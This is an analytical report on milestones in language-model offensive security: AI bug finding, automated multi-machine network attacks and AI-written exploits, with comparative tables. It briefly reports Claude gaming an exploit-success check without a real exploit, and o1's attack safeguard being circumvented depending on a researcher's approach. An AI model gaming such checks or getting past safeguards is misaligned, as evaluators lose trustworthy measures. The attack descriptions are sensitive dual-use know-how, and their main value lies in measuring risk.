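The restriction to *memory-safety* bugs is the least persuasive of those in Google's claim. It excludes Protect AI's Vulnhuntr and ZeroPath's scanner, which both appeared in October 2024. One bug Vulnhuntr found let an attacker run commands on a server, which is more useful to an intruder than a crash that might be exploitable. The team did have a technical reason for the restriction, because Naptime concentrated on C and C++ programs, where memory bugs are common and a crash proves them automatically. But readers can easily miss it. ITPro opened by reporting the first unknown bug found by an AI tool, and explained the narrower claim in the next paragraph. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* did mention Protect AI's tool, as a parallel effort.

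The remaining qualifier, *widely used*, could also exclude Ortega, because SQLite runs in phones, browsers and countless other programs, while far fewer people use OpenBSD. But the flawed version of SQLite never reached the public, and the crash report places the faulty function in the source file of SQLite's command-line program, not in the core database. Google is right that catching a bug before release is the best outcome for users, but it also means the flawed code was not widely used. One Google employee called the bug a "small needle" in the internet's haystack, according to IT Brew (2024), which seems apt.

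| Earlier or rival find | Public by 1 November 2024 | Found by an agent | Exploitable | Memory-safety bug | Widely used software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University fuzzers (TitanFuzz, KernelGPT, ChatAFL) | Yes | No | Perhaps some | Some | Yes |
| OSS-Fuzz, cJSON and libplist | Yes | No | Not stated | Probably | Yes |
| Ortega, OpenBSD | Yes | Probably not | Plausibly | Yes | Debatable |
| Team Atlanta, SQLite | Yes | Partly, shares unknown | No | Yes, in a loose sense | Yes |
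| Vulnhuntr, Python projects | Yes | Nearly | Yes | No | Some |
| ZeroPath, web applications | Yes | Yes, with fixed rules | Some | No | Some |
| OSS-Fuzz, OpenSSL | The bug, but not the method | Nearly | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Big Sleep, SQLite | Yes | Yes | Likely, no exploit published | Yes | Yes, but not the faulty version |

Ortega objected within days. Kevin Poireault's article for *Infosecurity Magazine* quotes him as calling the claim "an honest mistake, quite common in academic circles" that Google's researchers could have avoided by googling it. His complaint is justified, because a careful search in October 2024 would have turned up his August message on a mailing list that security professionals read. The Big Sleep team could have cited it alongside Team Atlanta's find.

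Google's claim is still defensible exactly as the team worded it, if "agent" has its usual meaning. Ortega was first to the broader achievement of finding an unknown, potentially exploitable memory bug with a language model that reads code. Google's fuzzing team was more careful than its colleagues. Its *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), published 19 days after the Big Sleep claim, described the OpenSSL flaw as "one of the first" that language models had discovered in critical software.

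### Confirmation in 2025

In May 2025 Sean Heelan, a security researcher, described finding a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2025-37899, with OpenAI's o3 model. It was a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back, and it was in the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan sent o3 the relevant source code without using an agent and asked it many times to look for this type of bug.

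He had begun with a known flaw as a test. Given about 3,300 lines of code around that flaw, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs and reported false flaws in 28. With about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in only one run of 100, but its other reports included the new one. Heelan was well placed to notice it because he had found the known flaw himself and understood the code. His result therefore supports Ortega's approach, in which an expert chooses the code, a model reads it and the expert sorts the output, more than it supports Google's. The new bug was harder because it depended on two network connections interfering with each other. Heelan also published how often the model had been wrong.

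Google announced its next notable find on 15 July 2025, saying that Big Sleep had helped to stop attackers from using an unknown SQLite flaw. Sandra Joyce (2025), a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that only attackers had known about the flaw and that they had been about to use it. She believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) identified the flaw as CVE-2025-6965.

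The flaw itself is well documented. Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, passed Google's technical report on to a public mailing list. SQLite keeps track of the columns that certain queries refer to by giving each one a number. When a query refers to more than 32,767 of them, the number no longer fits in the space reserved for it and turns negative, and SQLite then reads and writes outside the memory set aside for the list. Google's timeline has the report on 28 June, the fix on 30 June and the publication of details on 25 August. (SQLite lists the fix under a version released on 28 June, a small discrepancy that does not affect the order of events.)

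Outsiders cannot check the story about the attackers in the same way. Joyce did not publish the intelligence behind it or explain how much that intelligence had narrowed the search. She said a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, which suggests that the agent started with a good idea of where to look. She also called the flaw critical, but Google's technical report rates its severity as high, and it scored 7.2 out of 10. The find does confirm that Big Sleep could identify a second serious bug in SQLite, this time in released versions. But the attackers knew about the flaw before Big Sleep found it, even if SQLite's developers did not.

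By August 2025 Google had reported 20 flaws found with Big Sleep, a figure that Slashdot (2025) relayed.

### The AI Cyber Challenge final

Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge on 8 August 2025, according to Georgia Tech (2025). Its leader, Professor Taesoo Kim, said that the team had started the competition as "AI skeptics" and now believed in using language models for security problems. Incorrect patches cost points, and Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm, attributed its second place mainly to making few mistakes in its patches, though the organisers had not yet released the data that would show this. The firm's system, Buttercup, had demonstrated 20 different kinds of flaw.

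Georgia Tech describes the winning system, Atlantis, as a fuzzer that the team enhanced with other techniques. One part, for C programs, relied on a heavily customised fuzzer and used language models only to supply and alter test inputs. Another, for several programming languages, paired a simpler fuzzer with models that worked out input formats and wrote test data. Team Atlanta deliberately made the parts different so that one could succeed where another failed. Combining fuzzers and models in this way makes it hard to say what the models contributed to any one find.

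The finalists also found bugs that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta reports four previously unknown flaws found during the competition in the abstract of its talk *ATLANTIS* (2025). *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, by the fourth-placed team, reports that its system found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, and reports patches for 14. These finds extended what Ortega and Google had shown, because the systems worked without human help on software that the teams had not chosen.

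Theori, another security firm in the competition, published records of its agents at work in *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025). In a practice round, the organisers supplied a copy of SQLite with planted bugs. Theori's system found some of those and also found unintended ways to crash the program, at least two of which mattered for security. One was a heap overflow in the feature that reads and writes zip archives. The other made SQLite read beyond the end of its memory when it opened a damaged archive. SQLite's developers fixed both on 5 August 2025, a year after they fixed Team Atlanta's bug on 6 August 2024.

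Theori's system received only the source code, without its history of changes, so it had less of a hint than Big Sleep. A first pass produced many rough bug reports. A cheap model then discarded the implausible ones, for less than a cent per report, and an agent studied the remaining code more closely and wrote a fuller description. Three agents then raced to write an input that caused a crash, and others wrote a fix. No person selected the bugs, and the agents wrote the crashing inputs without help from a fuzzer. The model's role is much clearer here than in Atlantis. The heap overflow is the same broad type of bug that Ortega reported and, like Big Sleep's bug, it was in code that belongs to SQLite's command-line program.

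The records also show that much of the effort failed. Theori spent hundreds of dollars per project on attempts that included false reports and bugs that could not occur in the version under test. In the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, the system spotted the same flaw in several runs but rarely triggered it. One successful attempt took 40 minutes and cost about $4.25. FreeRDP's developers had already fixed the flaw by then, but only after the organisers copied the code and the model's training data ended, so it counts as a rediscovery. Theori's fuzzers had run for many hours on many processors without finding it.

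All seven finalists published their code, but few outsiders could use it. Chin, Kim and colleagues explain that each system depended on cloud infrastructure that disappeared after the competition. They moved Atlantis to a framework that runs on ordinary machines and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high severity, in eight projects that OSS-Fuzz already tests. This showed that the system worked outside the contest, but it was not independent confirmation, because most of the team works at Georgia Tech, where Atlantis originated.

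### Hundreds of bugs at a time

Soon afterwards, security firms went from finding single flaws to finding large batches. AISLE, a start-up that builds automated bug-finding tools, reported three unknown flaws in OpenSSL in October 2025. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, it then claimed to have found all twelve flaws that OpenSSL announced in a single release. Outside experts had examined this code for two decades, and Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) notes that it had survived millions of CPU-hours of fuzzing, far more than the 150 hours in Big Sleep's comparison. OpenSSL's maintainers accepted the flaws as real, which makes this stronger evidence than a company's own count.

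AISLE also acknowledged the damage that AI reports can do. It mentioned in the title of its post that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had cancelled their scheme for paying people who report bugs. In AISLE's view, AI was lowering the quality of the typical report, which it called "slop", while raising the quality of the best ones. Maintainers have to read all the reports to tell the good from the bad.

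On 5 February 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangers of the company's models, reported more than 500 validated high-severity flaws in open-source software, found with a model that was apparently Claude Opus 4.6. This was the first large-scale result from a safety-motivated group, and it came 15 months after Google's announcement and almost 18 after Ortega's message. Anthropic had already reported smaller finds in late 2025, including two unknown flaws in smart contracts, which are small programs that hold money on a blockchain. Counting smart contracts as real software would move the date a few months earlier, but it would still fall after Google's and Ortega's. Although DeepMind took part in Big Sleep, the project does not count as safety-motivated because its declared purpose was to find bugs for defenders rather than to measure danger.

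Some people dismissed the figure of 500 as advertising. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, who replied that researchers he knew did not think it was a joke. He argued that language models are unusually well suited to finding bugs, because flaws follow patterns, a huge number of past flaws are public and a program can test each guess. When a reader of AISLE's post brought up Anthropic's announcement, the firm's founder welcomed it as a leading AI company coming to "validate" what AISLE was already doing, and the dates support his claim that AISLE was earlier.

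The dispute then shifted to whether only the most advanced models could do this. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found an old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD. FreeBSD's developers fixed it on 26 March 2026, and an outside firm published an exploit three days later. AISLE then tested eight openly available models on the flaw. All eight detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* concludes from this that Anthropic's claim to exceptional ability is no longer tenable.

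That conclusion goes too far. The flaw was already known when AISLE ran its test, and recognising a bug in preselected code is the easier part of the job. Glazunov and Brand had made the same point about exercises in 2024. AISLE's result does show that reading the code was not the obstacle, and that a good system for choosing what to read might make up for a weaker model. A fair test would give a cheap model all of FreeBSD without hints and count both the real flaws and the false alarms.

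Mozilla's experience with Firefox partly supports both sides. Bobby Holley, its chief technology officer, credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. He added that his team had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found.

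## Breaking into networks of several machines

Exploiting a flaw usually gives an intruder access to only one machine. A company's customer records, or the accounts that control its whole network, tend to be on other machines that can't be reached from the internet. The intruder therefore breaks into an exposed machine, searches it for stored passwords and neighbouring machines, uses what they find to get into one of those, and repeats this until they reach their goal. Security staff call the move from one machine to the next lateral movement. Each step depends on the one before, so a single wrong command can end the attack.

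Claims that language models can break into networks of several machines vary widely in strength. The weakest is that a model can carry out single steps of an attack on a simulated company network. A stronger claim is that a model can get from its starting point to its final goal across several machines, using a scaffold that researchers built for network attacks. The strongest is that a model can do the same with only a command line and tools anyone can download.

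Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Microsoft showed in March 2024 that AI could carry out single steps of a network attack. Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic demonstrated a whole attack in January 2025, using a purpose-built scaffold. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a whole attack using ordinary tools, three months before AISI published a better-known result. All of these attacks were on simulated networks.

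### Single steps inside a company network

The agents of 2023 each attacked one machine. In *AUTOATTACKER*, Xu, Stokes and colleagues (2024) studied what an intruder does after getting in. They built a small simulated office network of Windows and Linux machines, including a domain controller, the server that manages accounts across a Windows network. They wrote 14 tasks for this network. Five needed one technique, such as uploading a file or gaining administrator rights. The other nine combined several techniques, and included logging in to another machine with a stolen password hash and encrypting files as ransomware does.

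Their system, AutoAttacker, divides the work into four parts. One summarizes what has happened so far, because GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text at once. Another proposes the next command. A third searches a store of commands that worked in earlier tasks and offers the most similar ones, and the last picks one command from the candidates. The system runs that command on the attacking machine and repeats the cycle for up to 30 rounds.

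GPT-4 succeeded in 41 of 42 attempts, three at each of 14 tasks, when the team set it to give its least random output. Xu and colleagues call this a perfect success rate, but they also report that it failed one of its three attempts at a task involving a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. GPT-3.5 completed only three of the tasks, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 completed none. The Llama models had too little knowledge of the attack tools and often failed to follow the required format.

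The team's help contributed a lot to the near-perfect score. For tasks that begin after a break-in, the team gave AutoAttacker a working connection to the victim machine. They turned off the antivirus software. They also supplied detailed objectives, and in one password-stealing task they told GPT-4 which tool to use. In the ransomware task, GPT-4 succeeded in all three attempts with a detailed objective. With only a general objective, it succeeded in all three if it could consult its record of earlier tasks and in none if it could not.

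The team also reset every machine before each task, so GPT-4 never had to deal with the effects of its earlier mistakes, as an intruder working through a whole network would. AutoAttacker showed that a language model could perform single steps of a network attack when the route was largely laid out for it. Credit for this goes to academics and to Microsoft, which sells both AI and security products and so does not fit neatly into any of the four groups.

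Four months later, Meta reported a much weaker result. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) let Llama 3 run commands on an attack machine against a Windows server with known vulnerabilities, and asked it to go through the main phases of a ransomware attack. In 85 runs, the model was good at finding open services and sometimes spotted a vulnerability, but its attempts to exploit one were "entirely unsuccessful". It never kept access to the server or affected any other machine. Wan and colleagues judged that Llama 3 posed a low risk of carrying out autonomous network attacks.

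The two studies are compatible, because AutoAttacker's later tasks began with access already in place, while Llama 3 failed at gaining access. Meta's researchers also used simple prompts, without a planner or any memory of past successes, and they say a more determined attacker might do better. Their target was a single server, so the test provides little evidence about lateral movement. They wrote that they knew of no other work measuring different models' capabilities in autonomous attacks, although Xu and colleagues had compared four models in March. Meta published the study on the day it released the largest Llama 3 model for anyone to download, so a reassuring result was convenient for the company. But it also published the test's code, which lets others check the result.

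### Incalmo and the first whole attack

*On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (Singer, Jain and colleagues, January 2025) reported a test on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The researchers modelled one on the network of Equifax, the American credit bureau that lost the personal data of about 147 million people in 2017, using the public report on the breach. They based another on the attack on the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline. The rest followed common company layouts or designs from earlier research. In nine of the networks, the goal was to copy out all the critical data. In the pipeline network, it was to reach the machines that control physical equipment.

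They began by giving three leading models an ordinary command line on a machine stocked with common attack tools. Each model had five attempts at each network, which makes 150 attempts. The only success of any kind came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which copied one file out of 25 in one attempt at one network. The researchers also tried PentestGPT, with a person typing in its suggestions, and it obtained nothing. They could not test OpenAI's o1, a newer model trained to reason at length, because a safeguard stopped it from carrying out attacks. (A team in Vienna used o1 to plan attacks in the same month, so the safeguard evidently depended on how a researcher approached the model.)

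Singer and colleagues then worked out why the models had failed. For each network, they drew an attack graph, a map of everything an attacker could achieve and the actions that lead from one achievement to the next. For two networks, they also carried out a successful attack by hand and compared the models' commands with their own. Depending on the model and network, 28% to 81% of the commands were irrelevant, such as trying to guess passwords where guessing could not work. Another 9% to 32% were relevant but contained a mistake, such as a wrong setting that made a scan miss a vulnerability. Of the 235 commands that were relevant and correct, 229 were scans that only found machines.

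In Incalmo, the system they built in response, the model no longer writes commands for the attack tools. It chooses among five kinds of task: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, search a machine for useful information, and copy data out. Conventional software called the action planner turns the chosen task into the right commands and runs them. A second component keeps an up-to-date record of the machines, services and passwords found so far, and a third uses that record to work out which routes to a given machine are open. The model can query both before it chooses its next task.

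On the Equifax network, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the steps and Incalmo carried them out. The model received a description of Incalmo's functions and a range of internet addresses. It asked for a scan, which found two web servers, and then told Incalmo to move to one of them. Incalmo selected and ran the exploit. The model asked for a search of the server, which found login details for 48 databases. It then moved to each database in turn and copied out the data. The model never wrote an exploit or a command for a scanning tool.

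With Incalmo, at least one of six models achieved every goal in five of the ten networks and at least one goal in four more. All six failed in the last network, where a model had to scan again from inside to find a vulnerable server. Singer and colleagues say in their abstract that models could carry out multistage attacks in nine of the ten networks. This overstates the result, because in four of those nine the best model achieved only some of its goals. The five complete successes are enough for the milestone.

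These results are also the best of five attempts, on the reasonable argument that an attacker can try again. Complete success was rarely reliable. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku in the pipeline network achieved it in all five attempts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved it in four of five in the Equifax network.

The scaffold mattered more than the model. When the team replaced the action planner with 19 ready-made low-level actions, no model achieved any goal in any network. The smaller, cheaper models with Incalmo beat the larger ones without it in nine of the ten networks. In one chain-like network, Haiku with Incalmo copied out all 25 files, while the larger Sonnet with an ordinary command line copied out one.

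The model chose the targets and the order in which to attack them. Incalmo worked out the routes through the network, and people wrote its five exploits and the software that applied them. The model often stopped after achieving one goal, though it could have asked Incalmo for the remaining routes. The experiments removed parts of Incalmo but never replaced the model with a fixed rule, such as "attack every machine you can reach, then search it". If such a rule had done as well, the achievement would belong to Incalmo. Without that comparison, the fairest reading is that a language model directed a whole attack while ordinary software carried it out.

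The networks in the Incalmo test had no defenders. Singer and colleagues said so and listed adding defenders as future work. They withheld the software at first while they warned the companies that make the models, so outsiders could not repeat the test in January 2025.

A later version of the paper, published under the title *Incalmo*, tests the system on 40 networks. It obtained critical machines or data in 37 of them, while the best earlier system did so in three. Writers often attribute these figures to the original paper, but the first version covers only ten networks. The larger test confirms and extends the January 2025 result but has a later date. Its standard of success is also closer to obtaining something, which Incalmo did in nine of the original networks, than to obtaining everything, which it did in five.

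The January version still establishes that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic were the first to demonstrate an attack on a whole network with a purpose-built scaffold, so academics and an AI developer share the credit. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, contributed indirectly, because Incalmo extends Caldera, MITRE's free program for imitating attackers.

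MITRE published its own tests of language models, OCCULT, a few weeks later. *CritBench* (2026), a set of tests about electricity substations, dates the OCCULT paper to February 2025. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, Kouremetis and colleagues wanted to replace the all-or-nothing scoring of hacking puzzles with repeatable simulations of realistic threats. They described three such tests and took the preliminary results as a sign that AI had become significantly more capable. OCCULT gave safety researchers a finer measure of the skills used in network attacks, but it appeared after both AutoAttacker and Incalmo, so it doesn't change who was first.

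### Two attempts at the same practice network

Most company networks run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The security firm Orange Cyberdefense publishes a free practice version called Game of Active Directory, or GOAD. It has five Windows servers divided into three domains, each with its own accounts and controller, and many deliberate configuration mistakes. Human testers train on it, and in 2025 two groups ran automated attackers against it.

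Happe and Cito, the Vienna researchers whose script had gained root on a practice machine in 2023, made the first attempt in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025). Their system combined two earlier ideas. OpenAI's o1 kept a task tree like PentestGPT's and chose the next task. GPT-4o then wrote commands to carry it out, read the results and corrected itself for up to ten rounds before reporting back. The system ran without human intervention and used standard tools that come with Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testers.

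The agent started inside the network without an account, as if an intruder had already found a way in. The researchers ran it six times, for two hours each, on 28 and 29 January 2025. It took over at least one account in every run and five different accounts in total. The average run cost $23.16 and ended with 6.5 promising leads that the agent had noted but not followed up. Happe and Cito calculated an average cost of $17.47 per compromised account, giving each run equal weight. Dividing the total cost by the 11 account takeovers gives about $12.60.

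Of the agent's commands, 35.9% were invalid. One password-cracking program failed 94% of the times the agent used it, mostly because the agent supplied a damaged or made-up hash. But the agent recovered from most of its errors, and some of its actions surprised the professional testers who read its logs. It opened text files in shared folders, found a password in a script and later used it. It also noticed the *Game of Thrones* theme and suggested passwords to match.

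Happe and Cito gave the agent a little help. They supplied a list of likely user names, which a real intruder might assemble from public sources, and warned it that some tools had been renamed. They also told it that the network dated from 2022, which makes a password like "Winter2022" easier to guess. GOAD and guides to solving it are public, so the models might have remembered parts of the answer. The researchers searched the logs for signs of this, such as a password that appeared before the agent could have found it, and saw none.

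Happe and Cito's agent never took over a domain. They describe their work as the first fully autonomous, model-driven system able to take over accounts in a "real-life testbed", which seems true if the claim is limited to their testbed, GOAD. AutoAttacker had already stolen credentials in a simulated Windows network, though with far more guidance, and Incalmo had completed whole attacks on other kinds of network. Happe and Cito's main contribution is to confirm AutoAttacker's result under harder conditions. They did not design the network around their agent, gave it no foothold on any machine, and let it choose its own route.

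They also made the work unusually easy to check. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report* (Happe and Cito, 2026) explains how to rebuild the whole experiment on a powerful desktop computer, and its code and complete logs are public. It also extends the tests to five combinations of models, including two that anyone can download. Although "RCR" stands for "replicated computational results", the report comes from the same two people and gives others the means to repeat the experiment independently.

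On 14 August, seven months after the Vienna runs, the press release *Horizon3's NodeZero® Becomes First AI to Fully Solve Game of Active Directory* (2025) announced that the security firm's product had taken over the whole network in 14 minutes, "50× faster" than a human expert. That multiple is based on the low end of the firm's estimate that a person would need 12 to 16 hours.

*NodeZero® vs. GOAD* (Sunkavally, 2025), a technical account published six days later, reports that the product, NodeZero, received only a range of addresses and no human help. NodeZero logged in with a password it found in the free-text description of a user's account, then worked along two routes at once. It controlled its first machine after 5 minutes 37 seconds, its first domain after 8 minutes 17 seconds, and all five machines and three domains after 14 minutes 25 seconds. Horizon3 had made the network harder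 than the standard version by installing the latest patches and running Microsoft's Defender antivirus on every machine.

The attack seems real and the account is detailed, but the label "AI" is questionable. Sunkavally never mentions a language model, and the press release mentions them only as systems that fail at this kind of task. It credits NodeZero's choice of targets to "graph-driven orchestration", which suggests a program that records what it has found and follows fixed rules for what to try next. That design is similar to Incalmo without the model, and belongs to the same tradition as the machines that played in DARPA's 2016 tournament.

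There is a little doubt about whether NodeZero worked without a language model. Happe and Cito argue that conventional security tools do not read free text for passwords and then use what they find, and that a language model helps with this. NodeZero found and used passwords this way twice, in the account description and in a script in a shared folder. Either conventional tools can do more than Happe and Cito allow, or a language model reads text somewhere inside NodeZero. Unless Horizon3 confirms that NodeZero uses a language model, its result is a first for automated attack software and does not count towards any of the milestones for language models.

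The press release also cites Carnegie Mellon research in which leading models reached less than 30% of the possible states in an attack graph, even with advanced prompting. A similar figure appears in the Incalmo paper, where models with an ordinary command line reached at most 1% to 30% of the states, depending on the network. The same paper reports 48% to 100% for models using Incalmo. Horizon3 left that out, and its release gives no indication that Carnegie Mellon had already shown a language model completing network attacks.

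Still, the models of early 2025 did worse than NodeZero on GOAD. The Vienna agent found some of the same openings, including the script with a password in it, and cracked the password of the user whose account led NodeZero to its last domain. But it did not gain control of any domain in two hours, while NodeZero took control of all three in 15 minutes.

### Whole attacks with ordinary tools

At the start of 2025, a language model could complete a network attack only if researchers had built software to carry out its decisions. When Anthropic wrote about the Carnegie Mellon networks during 2025, its models still needed Incalmo to complete attacks. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, without Incalmo, had copied out all the simulated personal data in a replica of the Equifax breach, using only a command line on a Kali Linux machine.

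A year earlier, the four models that did best on the Equifax network with Incalmo had reached only 0.8% of the states in the network's attack graph without Incalmo, and none had taken any data. Sonnet 4.5 did the work itself that Incalmo's action planner had done for the earlier models. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so the test may have been run a few months before the report came out.

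This result calls for some caution, because Anthropic was testing its own model and said that the model succeeded without the special tools on only a minority of the networks. The Equifax breach is also one of the best documented in history, and the replica uses the same vulnerabilities, which any large model will have read about in training. An attacker who has broken into a web server and found the login details then repeats much the same actions for each of the 48 databases. Doing this correctly 48 times is an achievement, since earlier models might have stopped after the first, but it is a different skill from finding a way through 32 separate obstacles.

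AISI tests the second skill. The institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and it counts how many steps a model finishes. Most of the models it tested never finished the whole attack, so counting steps shows differences that a pass-or-fail score would miss. When AISI allowed 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, finished 1.7 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished 9.8, less than a third of the steps.

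In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts, in the same evaluation that covered its expert-level exercises. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, so the results are not directly comparable with the averages above. With that larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. The budget therefore explains some of the increase from 9.8 steps to full completion, though Mythos Preview was clearly better than Opus 4.6 with the same number of tokens.

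In May 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. That was double the success rate of a month earlier, but with only ten attempts each time, the difference could easily be luck. Together, the two reports give firmer support to the more modest claim that the model can finish the attack but often does not.

| Published | Who tested | What the attacker started with | Best result |
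|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Xu and colleagues (AutoAttacker) | Detailed objectives and, for later stages, access to a machine | 41 of 42 attempts at separate tasks |
| July 2024 | Wan and colleagues (Meta) | Command line, simple prompts | No working exploit in 85 runs |
| January 2025 | Singer and colleagues (Incalmo) | Address range, purpose-built scaffold | Every goal in 5 of 10 networks |
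| February 2025 | Happe and Cito (Vienna) | Place on the network, list of likely user names | Five accounts, no domain |
| August 2025 | Sunkavally (Horizon3) | Place on the network, no evident language model | All five machines and three domains |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Command line, ordinary tools | All the data in the Equifax replica |
| April and May 2026 | AISI | Access to the network, ordinary tools | All 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 |

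By publication date, Anthropic was the first to show a model carrying out a whole attack with ordinary tools. Carnegie Mellon shares some of the credit because its researchers had built the test networks. The milestone concerns carrying out a whole attack, whatever its source, so Anthropic's result seems to count even if Sonnet 4.5 was following a famous script. Human intruders also reuse old attacks. If the milestone required a route the model could not have read about, AISI would be first, in April 2026. AISI also confirmed Anthropic's result independently and extended it to a longer attack. Its evidence came later but is stronger than Anthropic's, because AISI is a government body that does not sell the model.

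AISI's range lacked two obstacles that an intruder would meet in practice. AISI gave the model initial access to the network, so it did not have to break in from outside. Llama 3 had failed completely at that stage in Meta's test, although models had improved a great deal in the meantime. Nobody was defending the network either, so a model could repeat failed attempts and do things that would normally set off alarms without being shut out. This probably matters more for a language model than for a careful human, since the agents in these studies relied heavily on trial and error. In the Vienna experiment, for example, one in three commands was a mistake.

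Among the tests described here, only Horizon3's account mentions antivirus software running on every machine, and the attacker in that test was probably not a language model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

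## Writing working exploits for newly found flaws

The agents in those network tests got in through already documented weaknesses. An exploit for an unfixed flaw can also get an intruder into an up-to-date machine. The next milestone is a language model writing a working exploit for a newly found memory-safety bug, meaning one with no public exploit. In the strict form, the model does this before the software's maintainers know about the bug. The milestone is limited to memory-safety bugs because, with many other flaws, finding the bug is most of the work. Vulnhuntr's reports of October 2024 already included sample attacks, but attacking a program that runs any command an outsider sends takes little more than the command.

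Sean Heelan, who had earlier found a Linux kernel flaw with OpenAI's o3, published the first working AI-written exploits for newly found flaws in January 2026. About seven weeks later, Anthropic published one for a much more widely used target. The security firm Calif then claimed a first of its own, and in April Anthropic reported the first exploit that clearly meets the strict definition.

### From a crash to control

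In the photo-viewer example above, an overlong caption overwrites memory that belongs to something else, and the program crashes. To take control, an attacker needs the program to keep running and follow their instructions, so they must choose what the caption overwrites and with what. They usually don't know where anything is in memory, because modern systems put code and data at random addresses. Other protections prevent data from running as code, or halt the program if a secret value next to the overwritten memory has changed. Browsers also use a sandbox to keep the process that handles a web page away from the user's files, and an attacker normally needs another flaw to get out of it.

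Anthropic's own tests show that taking control of a program is much harder than crashing it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and grading the worst crash on five levels. Claude Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest levels and took complete control of the program's execution, the highest level, on ten targets. Claude Opus 4.6 caused well over 200 crashes on the lower levels but did not take control of any target.

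As in Anthropic's patch tests, a program determines success by checking for an effect that only a real exploit should produce. Anthropic had to tighten one such check several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass it without a real exploit. Older flaws again raise the problem that a model may remember the answer. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit older Linux flaws, the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs.

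### Heelan's exploits for QuickJS

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026), published on 18 January 2026, describes an experiment on QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. An agent Heelan built on Claude Opus 4.5 found a previously unknown bug in QuickJS. He then asked agents based on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for the bug in six scenarios, which varied the protections switched on and what the exploit had to do, such as opening a command line or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

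In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a given text to a file. Heelan had switched on six protections, including randomized memory addresses and a sandbox, and had removed QuickJS's functions for handling files. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents he was running at the same time. Most of the other challenges took less than an hour. Heelan gave each agent ten runs but did not report a success rate in his post.

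Heelan chose the target, built the agents and set the scenarios. The agents read the code, used a debugger and tried things out, and a program tested each result automatically. He published the code, the prompts and the agents' raw output. Heise's *AI and Security* praised him for this, contrasting his study with reports of attacks that readers must take on trust.

Heelan also noted that QuickJS is at least ten times less complex than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, with about a tenth of the code. He added that the agents got past protections through gaps that human exploit writers already know, though he could find no published example of GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario. He calls the bug a zero-day but does not say when QuickJS's maintainers learned of it, so his exploits may not meet the strict form of the milestone.

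The result changed Heelan's expectations. In May 2025, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, he had told expert exploit developers that "the machines aren't about to replace you". That post reported a bug but no exploit. Eight months later he wrote that he was now limited by his budget rather than by the models.

### Firefox without its sandbox

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published its first browser exploit on 6 March 2026. Over two weeks, Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic (2026) then gave the model the bugs reported to Mozilla and asked it to write exploits. To succeed, the model had to read a file on the test machine and write a copy elsewhere, which a web page cannot normally do. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

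Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, analysed one of the two successes. They had run the test about 350 times, varying the hints about which code to look at. The target was a stripped-down copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox and some of the browser's other protections, so the exploit would not have worked on an ordinary user's computer. They suspected that this bug was easier to exploit than the others. Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, failed.

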